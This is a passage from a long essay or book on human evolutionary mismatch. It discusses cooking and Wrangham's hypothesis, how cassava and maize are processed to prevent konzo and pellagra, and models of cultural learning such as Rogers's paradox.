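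The surveys support the view that people depend partly on cooked food. A strict raw diet often leaves people thin and can suppress fertility, which would be a serious handicap over many generations. But three-quarters of the women and 85 per cent of the men were not underweight, so some people can evidently get by on mostly raw food when they have access to a supermarket.

### Wrangham's hypothesis

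Richard Wrangham argues that this dependence is very old and that cooking helped to produce *Homo erectus*, which appeared about 1.9 million years ago. It had smaller teeth and a larger body and brain than earlier human relatives. On Wrangham's account, cooked food was soft and digestible enough to make large teeth and a large gut unnecessary. The energy saved by a smaller gut and the extra energy from cooked food then supported a bigger brain.

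Living humans fit the pattern. Wild chimpanzees chew for four to six hours a day, while humans usually chew for less than one. Humans use 6 to 7 per cent of a meal's energy digesting it, about half the average for mammals. Yet male human foragers use 44 per cent more energy a day than male chimpanzees, after adjustment for body size. Because humans use more energy but are less equipped to extract it from food, they must eat richer or better-prepared food.

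Evidence from living humans cannot show when the change happened. Guts do not fossilise, so researchers have to infer the size of *Homo erectus*'s gut from the shape of its skeleton. If small teeth are the main evidence for early cooking, the case for it depends on ruling out other explanations for them. Independent support has to come from traces of fire.

### The dates of fire

| Approximate age | Place | Evidence |
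|---|---|---|
| 1.79 to 1.07 million years | Wonderwerk Cave, South Africa (lower layer) | Burnt animal bones deep inside the cave |
| 1.5 million years | Koobi Fora, Kenya | Burnt sediment and stone tools in the open, where wildfire is possible |
| 1 million years | Wonderwerk Cave (upper layer) | Ash with burnt bone, stone and sediment |
| 800,000 years | Gesher Benot Ya'aqov, Israel | Repeated burning in the same spots |
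| 400,000 years | Barnham, England | Tools for making fire |

The oldest of these dates comes from *New evidence for Early Pleistocene use of fire at Wonderwerk Cave* (Marin-Monfort, Shaw and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested small bones that owls had left on the cave floor. All 32 white and grey bones from the lower layer had been burnt, and they lay about 30 metres from the entrance, too deep for a wildfire to reach. The researchers conclude that early humans carried burning material in from wildfires and tended it until it went out. They found no evidence of cooking. In *Ancient human ancestors may have first used fire 1.79 million years ago* (Mehra, 2026), Nick Ashton, an archaeologist at the British Museum, called the evidence of fire strong but noted the wide range of dates.

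Evidence of cooking itself starts later. Irit Zohar and colleagues argued in 2022 that people at Gesher Benot Ya'aqov cooked fish about 780,000 years ago. Their evidence was carp teeth from the site that had been exposed to low, steady heat. Starch in hardened plaque on Neanderthal teeth shows that Neanderthals ate cooked plants by about 50,000 years ago.

Making fire is a separate skill from keeping it. In December 2025, a team led by the British Museum announced that people at Barnham in Suffolk had made fire about 400,000 years ago. The team found baked clay, flint hand axes shattered by heat and two fragments of iron pyrite, a mineral that gives off sparks when struck with flint (PBS, 2025). People had brought the pyrite to the site (Nature Asia, 2025), and *Neandertals mastered fire-making tools 400,000 years ago* (Science News) describes campfires lit there several times. Before this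 find, the oldest firm evidence of fire-making was about 50,000 years old and came from northern France.

The body of *Homo erectus* began to change before the earliest accepted evidence of fire use, or at best at about the same time, and more than a million years before the earliest known fire-making. The gap before fire-making is a difficulty for Wrangham's hypothesis, which requires regular cooking. Someone with a small gut who could cook only after a lightning strike would go hungry for much of the year, so selection would not favour a small gut.

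The gap may be narrower than it looks. Fires leave few lasting traces, and *Neandertal fire-making technology inferred from microwear analysis* points out that discarded pyrite crumbles in damp air, which would remove much of the evidence for fire-making. People can also keep a fire going for a long time without knowing how to start one. These are good reasons not to treat 400,000 years ago as the beginning, but they are not evidence that anyone cooked daily 1.9 million years ago. Wrangham's date is possible, but the evidence for it is mostly anatomical.

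### Meat and stone tools

The main rival explanation is that eating meat, which packs a lot of energy into a small volume, allowed humans to manage with a smaller gut. This fits the dates better, because early humans were using stone tools on meat at least 2.5 million years ago, well before *Homo erectus*. Other evidence for a long history of meat eating includes humans' weak ability to make taurine, a nutrient found only in animal tissue, and the three species of tapeworm that use humans as their main host.

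Human teeth cut raw meat poorly, but a stone flake can slice it. Katherine Zink and Daniel Lieberman measured people chewing raw meat and root vegetables, and calculated in 2016 that early humans could have chewed 17 per cent less often and 26 per cent less forcefully if meat made up a third of their diet and they sliced it and pounded their tubers. Slicing and pounding would explain smaller teeth without fire. They explain the extra energy less well, because pounding did little for Carmody's mice, so the rival account depends on early humans getting a good deal of meat.

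*A bioenergetic approach favors the preservation and protection of prey, not cooking* proposes that people first kept fires to preserve meat and guard it from other animals. It estimates that gathering plants yields only about 1,443 calories an hour, so even if cooking added a fifth, the gain would be small compared with the return from a large carcass. A small gain can still matter in weeks when hunters bring nothing home.

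Carmody and Wrangham accept that meat and pounding contributed. Their best argument for cooking is that modern raw-food eaters can buy butchered meat and use blenders, yet still do badly. But this evidence comes from people alive today, whose bodies could have come to need cooking long after *Homo erectus*.

The genetic evidence also fits a later date. In *Genetic Evidence of Human Adaptation to a Cooked Diet*, Carmody, Dannemann and colleagues (2016) fed 24 mice raw or cooked food for five days and identified the liver genes whose activity changed with cooking. Among these, the genes whose activity also differs between humans and other primates showed signs of selection in the human lineage more often than expected by chance. The genetic changes predate the split from Neanderthals, so the adaptation began at least 275,000 years ago. Using mouse livers to identify human genes is indirect,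 and selection may have acted on some of those genes for reasons unrelated to cooking. Considered with the archaeology, though, meat and stone tools most likely began the change in teeth and guts, and cooking continued it once fire became reliable.

### How a made condition becomes a need

The argument about mismatch requires only that people have cooked regularly for long enough to change their bodies, so it can hold even if Wrangham is wrong about *Homo erectus*. Carmody and Wrangham date the start of cooking to at least 250,000 years ago. At 20 years per generation, that is 12,500 generations, compared with about 600 since farming began.

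A population that cooks every day has less use for large teeth and a long gut, both of which take energy to grow and maintain. Individuals born with slightly smaller ones do at least as well as their neighbours, so the average shrinks over many generations. Their descendants then get too little from raw food, so cooking, which at first only improved the diet, becomes necessary. The body now depends on skills, such as lighting a fire and roasting a tuber, that are not inherited genetically and that each generation has to learn from the last.

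Cooking allowed selection to act in a new direction, whereas clothing mostly reduces the need for genetic change. Cooking is therefore inceptive niche construction. Humans also depend on it more than they depend on glasses, because a population that lost the ability to cook might have trouble maintaining its numbers.

In the notation of Lloyd and colleagues, cooked food was the new environment, E2, for the first people who ate it. For people today it is part of E1, the environment in which their teeth and guts evolved, and a strict raw diet is the new environment that does harm. By the standard mismatch theorists use, a roast tuber is therefore more natural for humans than a raw one, although advocates of raw food often call raw food natural. Any comparison of modern food with an ancestral diet has to count cooking and cutting as part of the ancestral diet.

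The body's adaptation to cooked food does not make recent foods safe. Cooking has had thousands of generations to shape the body, while industrial food has had about nine. Refined sugar has little in common with the cooked tubers and meat to which the body adapted, except that all of them are processed.

Liking a food doesn't mean the body has adapted to it. In one experiment, captive great apes offered raw and cooked food either preferred the cooked food or had no preference, though their ancestors never cooked. The taste for soft, easily digested food is probably older than cooking and may have encouraged people to start cooking.

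The extra energy from cooking is now often unwelcome. In a Harvard press release, *Study finds cooking increases energy from meat, may have driven human evolution* (2011), Carmody asked whether it is still a benefit to people who already have too much. Shoppers cannot easily allow for it, because food labels overstate the calories the body gets from lightly processed food. If two meals have the same calorie count on the label, the softer, more thoroughly cooked one will usually provide more energy.

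## How cassava and maize are made safe to live on

Heat makes most foods safer and easier to digest, but it is not enough for cassava and maize, two of the world's main staples. Cassava, a starchy root grown throughout the tropics, releases cyanide, and boiling a bitter root whole may leave half of the poison in it. Maize contains no such poison, but people who eat little else can develop pellagra, a disease of the skin, gut and brain caused by a lack of the vitamin niacin. People in the Americas domesticated both plants and found ways to prepare them that prevent most of this harm. Farmers on other continents later adopted the crops, often without the full preparation, which made many people ill.

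### How cassava releases cyanide

Cassava cells store linamarin, a sugar compound that can release cyanide. The enzyme that starts the release, linamarase, sits in the cell walls, so the two stay apart in an undamaged root. When an insect chews the root or a cook grates it, the cells break and their contents mix. Linamarase removes the sugar and leaves an unstable compound, acetone cyanohydrin, which then breaks down further:

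linamarin → acetone cyanohydrin → hydrogen cyanide + acetone.

According to Nzwalo and Cliff's (2011) review of konzo, a paralysing disease linked to cassava, the second reaction happens spontaneously above pH 5 or above 35°C, and another enzyme can speed it up. Hydrogen cyanide boils at about 26°C, so a lot of it escapes from damp pulp spread out in the open.

Researchers usually report the total cyanide that a food could release, in milligrams per kilogram. *Tropical Plantains, Tubers, and Roots* gives 100 to 500 mg per kilogram for fresh bitter cassava roots. It gives a lethal dose of 0.5 to 3.5 mg per kilogram of body weight, so 10 mg could kill a 20 kg child. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, allows up to 10 mg per kilogram of cassava flour.

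Sweet varieties contain much less. *Naturally Occurring Plant Food Toxicants and the Role of Food Processing Methods* reports 38 mg per kilogram in the flesh of sweet roots and 310 mg in the flesh of bitter ones, with more in the peel of both. People can eat sweet roots after peeling and boiling them, but bitter roots need more processing.

### From raw root to flour

The Tukanoan peoples of the Colombian Amazon live mainly on bitter cassava, and the anthropologist Darna Dufour studied how they make it safe. Women peel and grate the roots, then wash and squeeze the pulp to separate starch, fibre and juice. They boil the juice to make a drink, and let the starch and fibre rest for about two days before baking them into flat bread.

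Peeling alone can remove half of the linamarin. Grating breaks the cells and starts the reaction, as a chewing insect would, but the gas escapes into the air. Washing and squeezing remove linamarin and cyanohydrin, which dissolve in water. An article in the Kenyan newspaper Nation describes Amazonian cooks repeating this several times.

Letting grated cassava stand gives the enzyme linamarase time to work. *On station trials to investigate options* (1997) compared several ways to process bitter roots that averaged 562 mg of cyanide per kilogram of dry weight. Grating the roots, letting the pulp stand and then roasting or sun-drying it brought every sample below 50 mg. Methods that broke up the root less, or gave the enzyme less time, left some samples above that level.

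Boiling or baking then drives off much of the remaining cyanide, but only if it comes late. Heat destroys the enzyme linamarase, so heating too early leaves linamarin that the enzyme would have broken down. *Evaluation of the health risks related to the presence of cyanogenic glycosides* reports that boiling, steaming, baking or frying fresh roots, whole or in chips, usually leaves at least half of the cyanide. Cassava leaves contain about ten times as much cyanide as the roots, yet pounding and then boiling them removes about 99 per cent, according to *Processing techniques to reduce toxicity and antinutrients of cassava* (2009). Pounding breaks the cells before heat disables the enzyme.

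In measurements of flour-making in Brazil, roots with 160 mg of cyanide per kilogram still had 149 mg after grinding, 68 mg after pressing and 5 mg after roasting. Grinding removes little cyanide because the wet pulp still holds most of what the broken cells have released. The table applies the same proportions to the flesh of a typical bitter root, with 310 mg, and to a drought-grown root with three times as much.

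| Stage | Typical bitter root (mg/kg) | Drought-stressed root (mg/kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Peeled | 310 | 930 |
| Ground | 289 | 866 |
| Pressed | 132 | 395 |
| Roasted | 9.7 | 29 |
| International limit for flour | 10 | 10 |

Careful processing brings the typical root just within the safe limit for cyanide but leaves the other root at almost three times that limit. Flat bread would contain about as much cyanide if baking removes as much as roasting does. Washing and a two-day rest, which the Brazilian method leaves out, should lower the levels further.

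Even long-established methods don't remove all the cyanide. Samples of tucupi, a sauce made from bitter cassava juice and sold by vendors in the Brazilian city of Belém, contained 56 to 157 mg of cyanide per kilogram. Fermentation can also hinder the last stage, the breakdown of cyanohydrin, because it makes the pulp acidic. Nzwalo and Cliff note that cyanohydrin in gari, a sour West African cassava meal, breaks down only slowly even at 100°C. Still, *Processing techniques to reduce toxicity and antinutrients of cassava* reports that soaking, fermenting and roasting together remove about 98 per cent of the cyanide.

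### Why farmers grow the bitter kind

Amazonian farmers mostly prefer toxic cassava varieties, even though they have safer ones. Wilson and Dufour (2017), in *Reliance Upon a Toxic Staple Crop*, explain this partly by yield. High-cyanide varieties produced more than low-cyanide ones both in ten Tukanoan gardens and in a control garden. The most likely reason is that they resist insects and disease better, although this comparison did not test that directly.

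Tukanoan women choose varieties mainly by the food they want to make. Wilson and Dufour suggest that the women can ignore yield because earlier farmers had already bred varieties that produce plenty. If so, bitter cassava became the staple because of its yield, and women now choose among the bitter varieties for taste and texture.

In the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), theft is another reason to grow bitter cassava. Banea, Bradbury and colleagues (2015), in *Konzo prevention in six villages in the DRC*, found that villagers grew almost only bitter cassava because thieves often took the sweet kind. A crop that nobody can eat straight from the ground is safer from neighbours as well as from insects. In every case the grower accepts more work in the kitchen for a more reliable harvest, which is worthwhile only if someone does that work every time.

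### What lime does to maize

FAO's *Maize in human nutrition* (1992) describes remains from Mexico that suggest people have grown maize for at least 7,000 years. Cooks in Mexico and Central America heat the dried kernels in water with mineral lime, which is alkaline. They soak the kernels overnight, rinse off the loosened skins and grind the rest into dough for tortillas. Farther north, many cooks used wood ash, which is also alkaline.

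The body gets niacin in two ways. It absorbs some directly from food, and it makes some from tryptophan, an amino acid in protein, at a rate of about 1 mg of niacin from 60 mg of tryptophan. The total supply is therefore

available niacin + tryptophan ÷ 60.

Most of the niacin in maize is chemically bound to larger molecules that human digestion cannot easily break, and maize's main protein, zein, contains almost no tryptophan. Cooking maize in an alkali breaks many of the bonds and frees the niacin.

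By a rough calculation, lime can make the difference between too little niacin and enough. If someone eats only maize, 500 grams dry weight a day, and each 100 grams contains 2 mg of niacin and 60 mg of tryptophan, the tryptophan yields 300 ÷ 60 = 5 mg of niacin. That is the whole supply if the body cannot use any of the bound niacin. If lime frees all of it, the supply rises to 15 mg. Preventing pellagra takes about 4.4 mg for every 1,000 calories, or about 8 mg on this diet. Lime's real effect is smaller, because people can absorb a little of the bound niacin and the cooking water carries some away.

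Beans could also make up the shortfall. A hundred grams of dried beans contains about 250 mg of tryptophan and 2 mg of niacin, together equivalent to about 6 mg of niacin. Added to untreated maize, they bring the total to 11 mg, so a family that eats beans every day can avoid pellagra without using lime.

### Lime, beans or both

In *Traditional Maize Processing Techniques in the New World* (1974), Solomon Katz, Mary Hediger and Linda Valleroy compared 51 societies in the Americas using ethnographic records. Those that grew and ate a lot of maize nearly always cooked it with an alkali, while those that relied on it less usually did not. Katz and colleagues concluded that societies could not have depended so heavily on maize without this treatment, because many of their members would have been malnourished.

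The pattern has other possible explanations. Lime loosens the skins and makes a dough that holds together, which saves labour, especially for people who grind maize every day. They would therefore adopt lime whether or not it improved their health. Neighbouring societies also copy one another, so the 51 societies are not 51 independent tests.

The survey also cannot separate the effect of lime from that of the rest of the diet, because many of the same farmers grew beans and squash alongside their maize. Laboratory studies have produced conflicting results on how much of the benefit comes from freed niacin, and some researchers attribute more of it to a better balance of amino acids in lime-cooked maize.

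In 1990 about 18,000 Mozambican refugees in Malawi developed pellagra in camps where the ration was mostly maize not treated with lime. Pellagra had been much less common before deliveries of groundnuts, which are rich in niacin, broke down. People who live mostly on maize can therefore stay healthy without lime if other foods supply enough niacin. Lime matters most to people who have little else to eat, and in the Americas it probably protected families through the months when beans ran out.

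### Pellagra in Europe and the American South

Maize reached Europe through Spain at the end of the fifteenth century, according to FAO, but Europeans did not adopt the habit of cooking it in lime. In 1735 the Spanish physician Gaspar Casal described pellagra among poor peasants in Asturias. By then maize had become a staple of the poor in parts of southern Europe, and in northern Italy many labourers lived on polenta, a maize porridge. An Italian survey in 1881 counted more than 100,000 people with the disease. Pellagra declined there as wages rose and labourers bought more varied food, decades before anyone identified niacin.

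The pellagra epidemic in the American South is harder to explain by a lack of knowledge. Settlers had learned from Native Americans how to make hominy by treating maize with lye or ash, and Southerners still knew how, but many poor families ate mostly untreated cornmeal, along with molasses and fatty pork. Around 1900, mills also began to remove the germ so the meal would keep longer. The germ contains the best protein in maize, so the new meal was probably less nutritious. In 1906, doctors at an Alabama asylum recorded 88 cases of pellagra, 57 of them fatal. By 1940, about three million Americans had had the disease and about 100,000 had died of it.

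Joseph Goldberger, a physician in the US Public Health Service, worked out fairly quickly that diet caused pellagra. In 1914 he added milk, eggs, meat and beans to the meals at two Mississippi orphanages, and the disease almost disappeared there. In 1915 he put eleven volunteers from a prison farm on a diet of maize, white flour, rice and syrup, and six developed signs of pellagra. Yet deaths did not peak until the late 1920s, at about 7,000 a year. Sharecroppers and mill workers could not afford the foods that would have protected them, and landlords often wanted cotton planted up to the door, leaving no room for a garden.

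Karen Clay, Ethan Schmick and Werner Troesken, in *The Rise and Fall of Pellagra in the American South* (2019), found that pellagra deaths fell where the boll weevil, an insect that destroys cotton, pushed farmers to grow more food. After the Mississippi flood of 1927, relief workers also gave out brewer's yeast, a cheap source of niacin.

Conrad Elvehjem and colleagues identified niacin as the missing nutrient in 1937. Millers and bakers began adding it to flour and bread within a few years, a wartime order required it in white bread from 1943, and several southern states required it in cornmeal. Pellagra was rare by the 1950s. Enrichment completed the decline, but deaths had already fallen by more than half by 1940, when little flour contained added niacin, so better diets account for much of it.

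Pellagra was nearly eliminated about 40 years after the first recognised epidemic. This was quick compared with the two centuries between Casal's description of the disease and the discovery of niacin, but long enough for children who grew up during the epidemic to have children of their own. The cause was clear after about ten years, and most of the remaining delay came from poverty.

### Konzo in central and eastern Africa

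Traders brought cassava to Africa more than 400 years ago. It grows on poor soils, survives drought, takes less labour than other staples and keeps in the ground until a family needs it. Nzwalo and Cliff report that African production rose from 35 million tonnes in 1965 to 90 million in 2000, partly because soils were losing fertility and fertiliser had become expensive.

In some of the poorest places where bitter cassava is the staple food, some people develop konzo, a permanent stiffness and weakness of both legs. It usually sets in within a week, often after a long walk or hard work. Children over three and women of childbearing age are most at risk. In the six villages that Banea and colleagues studied, 68 per cent of patients could walk without a stick, 27 per cent needed one or two, and 5 per cent could not walk.

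An Italian doctor first described konzo in the Belgian Congo, now the DRC, about 80 years before Nzwalo and Cliff's review. They counted 6,788 reported cases up to 2009:

| Country | Reported cases |
|---|---|
| DRC | 3,459 |
| Mozambique | 2,404 |
| Cameroon | 469 |
| Tanzania | 359 |
| Central African Republic | 97 |

The true number is certainly higher. An unofficial estimate for the DRC alone in 2000 was 100,000. Health workers missed many cases because the disease occurs in remote villages and looks like polio. In Mozambique in 1981, they first suspected a virus.

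Cyanide seems to cause konzo only in people who are also short of protein. The body attaches sulphur to cyanide to form thiocyanate, which is less toxic and leaves in urine. The sulphur comes from two amino acids in protein that cassava roots largely lack, so someone who lives on cassava takes in cyanide but little of the sulphur needed to detoxify it. In outbreaks in Mozambique, the DRC and Tanzania, people only 5 km from the worst-affected villages had almost no konzo. They belonged to the same ethnic groups but ate fish, or meat from the forest, or lived in towns.

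Baguma, Malembaka and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Konzo Risk Factors in Three Areas Differently Affected by Spastic Paraparesis*, looked at the two causes separately in the eastern DRC. On Idjwi, an island with fish and fertile soil, 63 per cent of the schoolchildren they tested had high levels of thiocyanate, but there had been no reported cases of konzo. Among 11 young konzo patients from Burhinyi, on the mainland, 82 per cent had high thiocyanate and 55 per cent were dangerously thin. Only 3 per cent of healthy schoolchildren from the same area were that thin. The comparison supports a large role for malnutrition, but there were few patients, their data were about ten years older than the others', and they may have lost weight because they were already disabled.

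It is still unclear how cyanide would damage the nerves. Nzwalo and Cliff point out that no other source of cyanide produces the same injury and that most of the evidence comes from comparing whole communities. Linamarin itself, or one of its other products, may cause the damage. Removing linamarin from the food removes all of these possible causes.

Most villagers with konzo know how to process cassava. In Kahemba, a badly affected district of the DRC, the usual advice is to soak the roots for three or four nights and then dry them. Kashala-Abotnes, Sombo and colleagues (2018), in *Dietary cyanogen exposure and early child neurodevelopment*, cite a study in which more than 72 hours of soaking removed 90 per cent of the cyanogens, the compounds that release cyanide. They also found that about a fifth of households soaked for fewer than three nights. Families cut the soaking short when they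 are hungry, and also when traders are buying, because they can then sell the roots sooner.

Cassava plants short of water produce two to four times as much linamarin, according to Nhassico, Bradbury and colleagues (2015), in *Use of the wetting method on cassava flour in three konzo villages*. Other crops also fail during a drought, so people eat more cassava and less protein, and they are too hungry to wait for the cassava to soak. During the Mozambican drought of 1981, more than 1,000 people developed konzo. War has similar effects, since people who may have to flee shorten the processing and soldiers steal finished flour. The moving-optimum model treats b, the share of each change that culture cancels, as fixed, but with cassava b falls when conditions are changing fastest.

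People in Amazonia eat bitter cassava, yet konzo is virtually unknown there. Their processing methods are thorough, but river peoples also catch fish, which would protect them even if some cyanide remained, so the contrast cannot show that Africa's problem is a missing technique. African cooks have several methods that work well in ordinary years. *The effectiveness of cyanogen reduction during cassava processing into miondo* (Agbor-Egbe, Mbome and colleagues, 1995) examines a village food in Cameroon whose makers soak, mash and press the roots until very little cyanide remains. Lack of knowledge is a likelier cause of konzo where cassava is new. Banea and colleagues warn that farmers are taking it up in areas where nobody yet knows how to process it.

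### The wetting method

The most promising remedy adds one step before cooking. A woman puts cassava flour in a basin and marks its level on the side. She stirs in water until the flour, which sinks at first, rises back to the mark. She then spreads the damp flour on a mat in a layer no more than a centimetre thick and leaves it for two hours in the sun or five in the shade. The water lets the remaining linamarase break down the remaining linamarin, and the resulting hydrogen cyanide gas escapes. She then cooks the flour as usual.

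Researchers field-tested the method in Mozambique in 2005 and took it to the Congolese village of Kay Kalenge in 2010. Nobody there developed konzo during the 18-month project. More than a year after it ended, women were still wetting their flour and had taught people in three nearby villages. Nhassico and colleagues report that the women were still wetting their flour after five years.

Banea and colleagues repeated the trial in six villages with 4,588 people, of whom 144 had konzo. They trained 10 to 12 leading women in each village, who trained the others. Between September 2013 and July 2014, average cyanide in the flour fell from 19–41 mg per kilogram, depending on the village, to 8–12 mg. By the end, 68 to 94 per cent of families used the method regularly, and there were no new cases. The trial had no comparison villages, but chance is an unlikely explanation, because 29 people in these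 villages had fallen ill in 2013 alone and the follow-up ran into July, usually the worst month.

They also tried to calculate how much cyanide and malnutrition each contribute. If T is the percentage of children with high thiocyanate and M the percentage of malnutrition in households with konzo, then the percentage of villagers with konzo, K, is

K = 0.06T + 0.035M.

The formula predicts 4.4 per cent for the village of Kinkamba, where the true figure was 5.2, but 5.3 per cent for Mutombo, where the true figure was 2.0. Mutombo has a health centre and clean water, which may explain the gap. The formula was fitted to only six villages, so it is a rough summary at best. It also adds the two causes together, although Banea and colleagues say that konzo needs both.

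The method did less well in Mozambique, where Nhassico and colleagues taught it in three villages that had seen little konzo since the drought of 2005. Only 30 to 40 per cent of households in two of the villages used it, and fewer in the third, Cava. Average cyanide in Cava's flour still fell from 64 to 25 mg per kilogram, and the share of children with high thiocyanate fell from 52 to 17 per cent. The researchers attribute the low uptake to a lack of new cases to worry people. They hope that women who have learned the method will return to it in the next drought, but the women will also be short of food and time then.

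Wetting flour is less reliable than adding niacin to it. A few thousand millers and bakers could protect millions of Americans from pellagra without those people doing anything, whereas wetting protects a family only on the days when someone does it. Most families in these villages make their own flour, so it can't be treated at a mill. The six-village trial cost $75,000, or about $16 a person. At that price, reaching all 250,000 people in Kahemba would cost about $4 million, which is modest for preventing a disease that disables people for life. By 2015, however, the Congolese projects had reached only about 10,000 people, some 80 years after doctors first described konzo.

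### Harm to children who can still walk

Counting cases of konzo may miss most of the damage from cyanide. Kashala-Abotnes and colleagues tested 114 children aged one to four in Kahemba, none of whom were on the local register of konzo patients. The flour in their homes averaged 52 mg of cyanide per kilogram, five times the international limit. Children from homes with more cyanide in the flour did worse on tests of early development and fine movement, such as handling small objects, even after the researchers adjusted for family wealth, nutrition and the mother's mental health. Each family gave one flour sample on one day, so the researchers could not track how exposure and development changed together over time, and poorer families may differ in ways they did not measure.

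In *Children's cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide*, Chen and Wu (2024) used this study to estimate the harm across the DRC. They assumed that each extra milligram of cyanide per kilogram of flour lowers a child's IQ by 0.19 points. The median in the flour samples they collected was 12.5 mg per kilogram, which implies a loss of about 2.4 points. A loss that small would be hard to notice in one child, but across a population it pushes more children below an IQ of 70, the usual threshold for intellectual disability. Chen and Wu estimated the increase at 1,643 children in every 100,000, nearly all with mild disability.

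The result is in disability-adjusted life years, which combine years lost to early death with years lived in poor health. For Congolese children under five, the lifetime total is 3.01 million, or about 600,000 for the children born in any one year. The hidden harm would then be more than 30 times the visible harm from konzo, which the World Health Organization estimates at 18,203 a year in six African countries combined.

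This estimate depends heavily on one small study from a district with unusually toxic flour. Kashala-Abotnes and colleagues' main estimates, for several outcomes, range from 0.08 to 0.15 points per milligram, all below the figure Chen and Wu used. Most of the flour samples also came from areas with konzo, and Congolese families in cities often eat much safer cassava. Dried cassava from Kinshasa's markets contained less than 3 mg per kilogram.

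Chen and Wu also assume that the harm is proportional to the dose, with no safe level. If they are right, flour that just meets the international limit still lowers a child's IQ by about two points, and the wetting method, which brings flour down to roughly that limit, prevents paralysis but not all of the damage to children's development.

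## How cultural learning finds solutions that people may not understand

Amazonian cooks made bitter cassava safe to eat long before chemists identified linamarin, the compound that makes it poisonous. In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue that most human know-how develops as people copy those around them, rather than from a few clever people working out solutions and teaching everyone else. They think the copied practices improve a little at a time until they are better than anything one person could have designed, and that people can use them without knowing why they work.

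Boyd and colleagues argue against Tooby, Cosmides and the psychologist Steven Pinker, who credit humans with an "improvisational intelligence" that lets them reason about cause and effect and solve new problems within a lifetime. In this view, learning from others mainly lets more people benefit from the work behind each discovery. Both sides accept that people both reason and copy. The disagreement matters for evolutionary mismatch because people who adapt mainly by reasoning could foresee a new harm, while those who mainly copy will respond only if the harm changes whom or what they copy.

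### Lost explorers and lost kayaks

Boyd and colleagues ask readers to imagine being stranded in November on King William Island in Arctic Canada, where winter months average between −25 and −35°C. A hunter needs a bow that can kill caribou from a distance but has only driftwood, horn and antler to make it from. A short bow made of these materials is liable to snap if the maker simply thickens it. Inuit bowyers made their bows thin from front to back and wide near the middle, and lashed a web of sinew to the back, where bending stretches the wood. The hunter also needs tailored skin clothes, a snow house, a lamp that burns seal fat and a way to spear seals through the ice.

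Sir John Franklin's expedition left Britain in 1845 with two ships and three years of food, and ice trapped the ships off King William Island in 1846. When food ran short, the men abandoned the ships and tried to walk out. All of them died, although the Netsilik Inuit had lived in the area for centuries. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903 and survived. He learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds.

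Franklin's men clearly lacked know-how they needed, which Amundsen could learn from the Netsilik. It is less clear that able people could never have worked it out themselves. Franklin's men had scurvy and possibly lead poisoning from their tins, and at first they could live on ship's food. There were also more than a hundred of them, while Amundsen had a crew of six and the local Inuit lived in small groups. Even skilled hunters might have struggled to feed so many people in one place.

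The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a better test, because they already knew how to live in the Arctic. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older and more knowledgeable members, and by custom the survivors buried the dead with their possessions. Explorers who wintered with them in 1853 and 1861 reported that they had no kayaks, bows or fishing spears, and that their snow houses lacked the long entrance tunnels that keep heat in. They could not hunt caribou and caught few fish in local streams. They remembered kayaks and bows but could not make them. In about 1862 a group of Inuit from Baffin Island arrived, and the Polar Inuit took up the lost tools at once. Around 1900 their kayaks still looked like the broad Baffin Island type, not the narrow West Greenland one, which suggests they had copied the newcomers' design instead of recovering their own.

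Useful know-how can therefore disappear for 40 years among people who would gain from it. Boyd and colleagues add that the population shrank in those years and grew afterwards, but the epidemic may account for some of the decline, and the arrival of new people for some of the growth. The loss also doesn't show that the old kayak-makers didn't understand their craft, because the survivors would have been just as helpless if the makers had understood it perfectly but died before teaching it. Both cases support the claim that one generation rarely reinvents what earlier ones accumulated, but they provide little evidence about whether people understand what they inherit.

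### Why cheap copying is not enough

Copying is usually cheaper than finding things out, so a population with imitators in it ought to do better than one without. Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, showed that this does not follow. The anthropologist Alan Rogers imagined an animal called the snerdwump, whose environment changes from time to time. Some snerdwumps learn for themselves which behaviour suits present conditions. Learning brings a benefit b but costs c, in time or in danger, so these individuals earn

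b − c.

Others copy a random member of the previous generation. They pay nothing, but what they copy may be out of date, and in that case it brings no benefit on average. If q is the chance that it is still useful, imitators earn

b × q.

Suppose b = 10 and c = 3. Individual learners always earn 10 − 3 = 7. While imitators are rare, nearly everyone they copy has learned from the environment recently, so imitators earn close to 10 and natural selection makes them more common. They then increasingly copy other imitators, and their information gets older. Imitation stops spreading when copies are right only 70 per cent of the time, because imitators then earn an average of 10 × 0.7 = 7. Both groups now average 7, the same as everyone earned before anyone copied.

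The number of imitators at that point depends on how often the environment changes. If p is the share of imitators and u is the chance of a change in each generation, then

q = (1 − p)(1 − u) ÷ (1 − p(1 − u)).

Setting q to 0.7 gives the final share of imitators:

| Chance of change per generation (u) | What the first imitator earns | Final share of imitators | Final average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
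| 1% | 9.9 | 98% | 7 |
| 5% | 9.5 | 88% | 7 |
| 10% | 9.0 | 74% | 7 |
| 20% | 8.0 | 42% | 7 |
| 30% | 7.0 | 0% | 7 |

Later researchers call this result Rogers's paradox. *When does selection favor learning from the old?* added age groups to the model, and the paradox remained. *Model 18*, an online tutorial that simulates a version of the model, shows that the paradox disappears if the environment never changes, because imitators can keep copying a behaviour that always works. The result also depends on Rogers's assumption that culture changes much faster than genes.

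Rogers's model implies that if culture helps people adapt, the benefit must come from something other than the effort people save by copying others. Rogers did not conclude that human culture is useless.

### Three ways round the paradox

Boyd and colleagues argue that copying can raise the average payoff only if it helps the population produce better information. They suggest three ways it might do this, all of which work less well when conditions change fast.

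People can learn for themselves when the evidence is clear and copy when it is poor. A hunter who happens to see how ice of a certain colour behaves on a windy day easily learns something that others could discover only with difficulty. In Rogers's terms, suppose that learning reduces the benefit by 1 for half of the population and by 5 for the other half, so the average reduction is still 3. The first half learn for themselves and end up with 9. If the environment changes in one generation in ten, the others get about 8.2 by copying, compared with 5 if they had learned for themselves. The average is then 8.6, compared with 7 if everyone learned for themselves. If the environment changes in three generations in ten, copying yields only 5.4 and the average falls to 7.2. At one generation in two, copying has no advantage and the average is back to 7. Fast change should therefore make people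 rely more on their own evidence, and where that evidence is hard to get, they lose most of the benefit of culture.

A related strategy is to copy others first and try individual learning only if the result is poor. According to *When does selection favor learning from the old?*, earlier modelling by Enquist and colleagues found that this strategy does better than either pure copying or pure individual learning. It lets people respond to a change within one generation if they can tell when a result is bad.

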